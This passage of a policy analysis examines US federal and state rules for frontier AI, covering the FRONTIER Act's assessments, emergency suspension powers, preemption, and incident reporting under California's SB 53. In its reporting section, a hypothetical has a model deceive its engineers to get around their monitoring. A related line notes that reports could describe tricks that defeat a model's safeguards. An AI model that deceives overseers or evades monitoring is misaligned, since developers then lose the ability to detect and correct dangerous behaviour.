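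The six-monthly assessments would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would have to judge whether each company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do that calculation reliably. Two competent assessors could examine the same model and disagree by a factor of 100, and the bill contains no formula for deciding between them. The annual audit is much easier because it checks whether the company did what it had promised.

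The commerce secretary would also have an emergency power to suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill oddly defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the risk has to be present, but the disaster doesn't have to be near or even likely. A company would certainly contest that reading. If the literal reading is right, a federal official could stop a model on weaker evidence than a judge would need for the injunctions that Florida and the four nonprofits want.

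A separate bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to a civilian department with rules open to public comment, whereas the June order put an intelligence agency in charge. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The argument for a security agency is that it already handles classified information about weapons and hacking.

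The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill would preempt some state rules, but its savings clauses would preserve other state laws. States could also help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could choose to receive companies' incident reports, and could sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules. But a state could not sue while the US attorney general was suing over the same violation, and a later federal lawsuit would put the state's case on hold. A lenient federal government could therefore sue first and settle cheaply, though states could still act if it did nothing.

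Moving these duties to the federal government would not remove the First Amendment problem either, because the bill also requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities.

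### The governors' division of labour

On 22 November the bipartisan National Governors Association published principles for dividing AI oversight between the federal government and the states. Its AI council is led by two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. Under the principles, the federal government would address national and international risks as companies develop AI, while states would protect consumers, workers and children and govern how people use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Humans must stay in control'*).

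This is close to the division the White House proposed in March, which also treated development as a federal matter. But the governors want the federal government to provide for independent safety reviews of advanced models and a duty to report serious incidents, and the White House had not asked Congress for comparable rules. The governors also urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and to consult the states first.

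They said safeguards should match "credible, evidence-based risks". That standard, like Newsom's 2024 demand for evidence, allows rules on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

### A reporting duty with national effects

SB 53 is hard to place on either side of the governors' line. Suppose a company trains a model in San Francisco and sells access to it in all fifty states. During internal work, the model deceives the company's engineers to get around their monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 requires the company to report this to California's emergency office even if nobody is hurt.

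The incident happened during development, which suggests that it is a federal matter. But the company and its engineers are in California, and states ordinarily regulate dangerous work within their borders. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* argues that courts probably could not separate development from use, and gives the example of a law that requires developers to report any safety tests they run but does not require them to run any. AI agents that retrieve data and adjust themselves while they work will make the boundary even harder to find.

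Federal officials are better placed to understand a company's report of a deceptive model. Judging whether the model could help build a weapon may take classified knowledge and specialists that a state emergency office doesn't have. That is a good reason for the company to tell Washington, but California should know too, because states and cities run most of the police forces and public health departments that would respond to an attack. Under the June order, the NSA could learn that a model was dangerous and have no duty to tell state or city officials.

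Secrecy is a better argument for limiting the number of recipients. A report might describe a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, and every office with a copy is another place someone could steal it from. Fifty state databases would be a bad idea, but one large federal database is an attractive target too. The Congressional Research Service warns that hackers may go after the model details and threat data that agencies collect under the June order.

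Companies would prefer a single set of rules, and the case for a national rule gets stronger as the duty it imposes gets heavier. Reporting incidents to several states adds little burden. From January, the San Francisco company will have 15 days to report to California and 72 hours to report to New York, and it can meet both deadlines by sending both reports within 72 hours. But if New York banned the release of a model that California allowed, the developer would have to give up its New York customers or change the product for everyone.

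States also have the wrong incentives when deciding whether to impose heavy rules. California has about 12% of the country's population but a much larger share of the leading AI companies, so it might regulate a national danger too lightly to protect local jobs and taxes. A state with no AI developers might regulate too heavily, because most of the cost would fall elsewhere. Congress represents everyone who would gain or lose, so it is the natural body to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

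But Congress has not decided. Just Security points out that AI's reach across state lines is a reason for Congress to regulate it, but does not by itself bar states from doing so. Until Congress acts, anyone arguing for federal control is arguing for a law that does not exist. If Congress removed SB 53 without replacing it, the San Francisco company would have no clear statutory duty to report the deception to anyone. A White House task force has reportedly told companies to disclose such behaviour, but that instruction is a poor substitute for a statute because the next administration can withdraw it.

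Supporters of state laws also argue that states can try out different rules before Congress picks one. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this, since its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, its 72-hour deadline is the same as New York's, and its annual audit resembles the one in the Illinois bill. So far, however, the states have given Congress legal text to borrow but no evidence of how well the rules work. Nobody has shown that a 72-hour deadline produces better reports than a 15-day one, and New York copied most of SB 53 before anyone could know whether it worked.

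Floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, would keep some of that experimentation. Trahan called for it in November 2026. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, that deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours. Developers would therefore face more than one set of rules, so those who want uniformity resist the idea.

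Courts can easily tell which of two deadlines is stricter, but different kinds of safeguards are harder to compare. A state might require no annual audit but protect whistleblowers better than federal law does. Congress would have to say whether states must meet the federal minimum on each duty or may offer a different package that is just as protective overall. Comparing each duty separately would be easier for courts, because they would not have to weigh audits against whistleblower protections. It would also let states keep the stricter parts of their laws.
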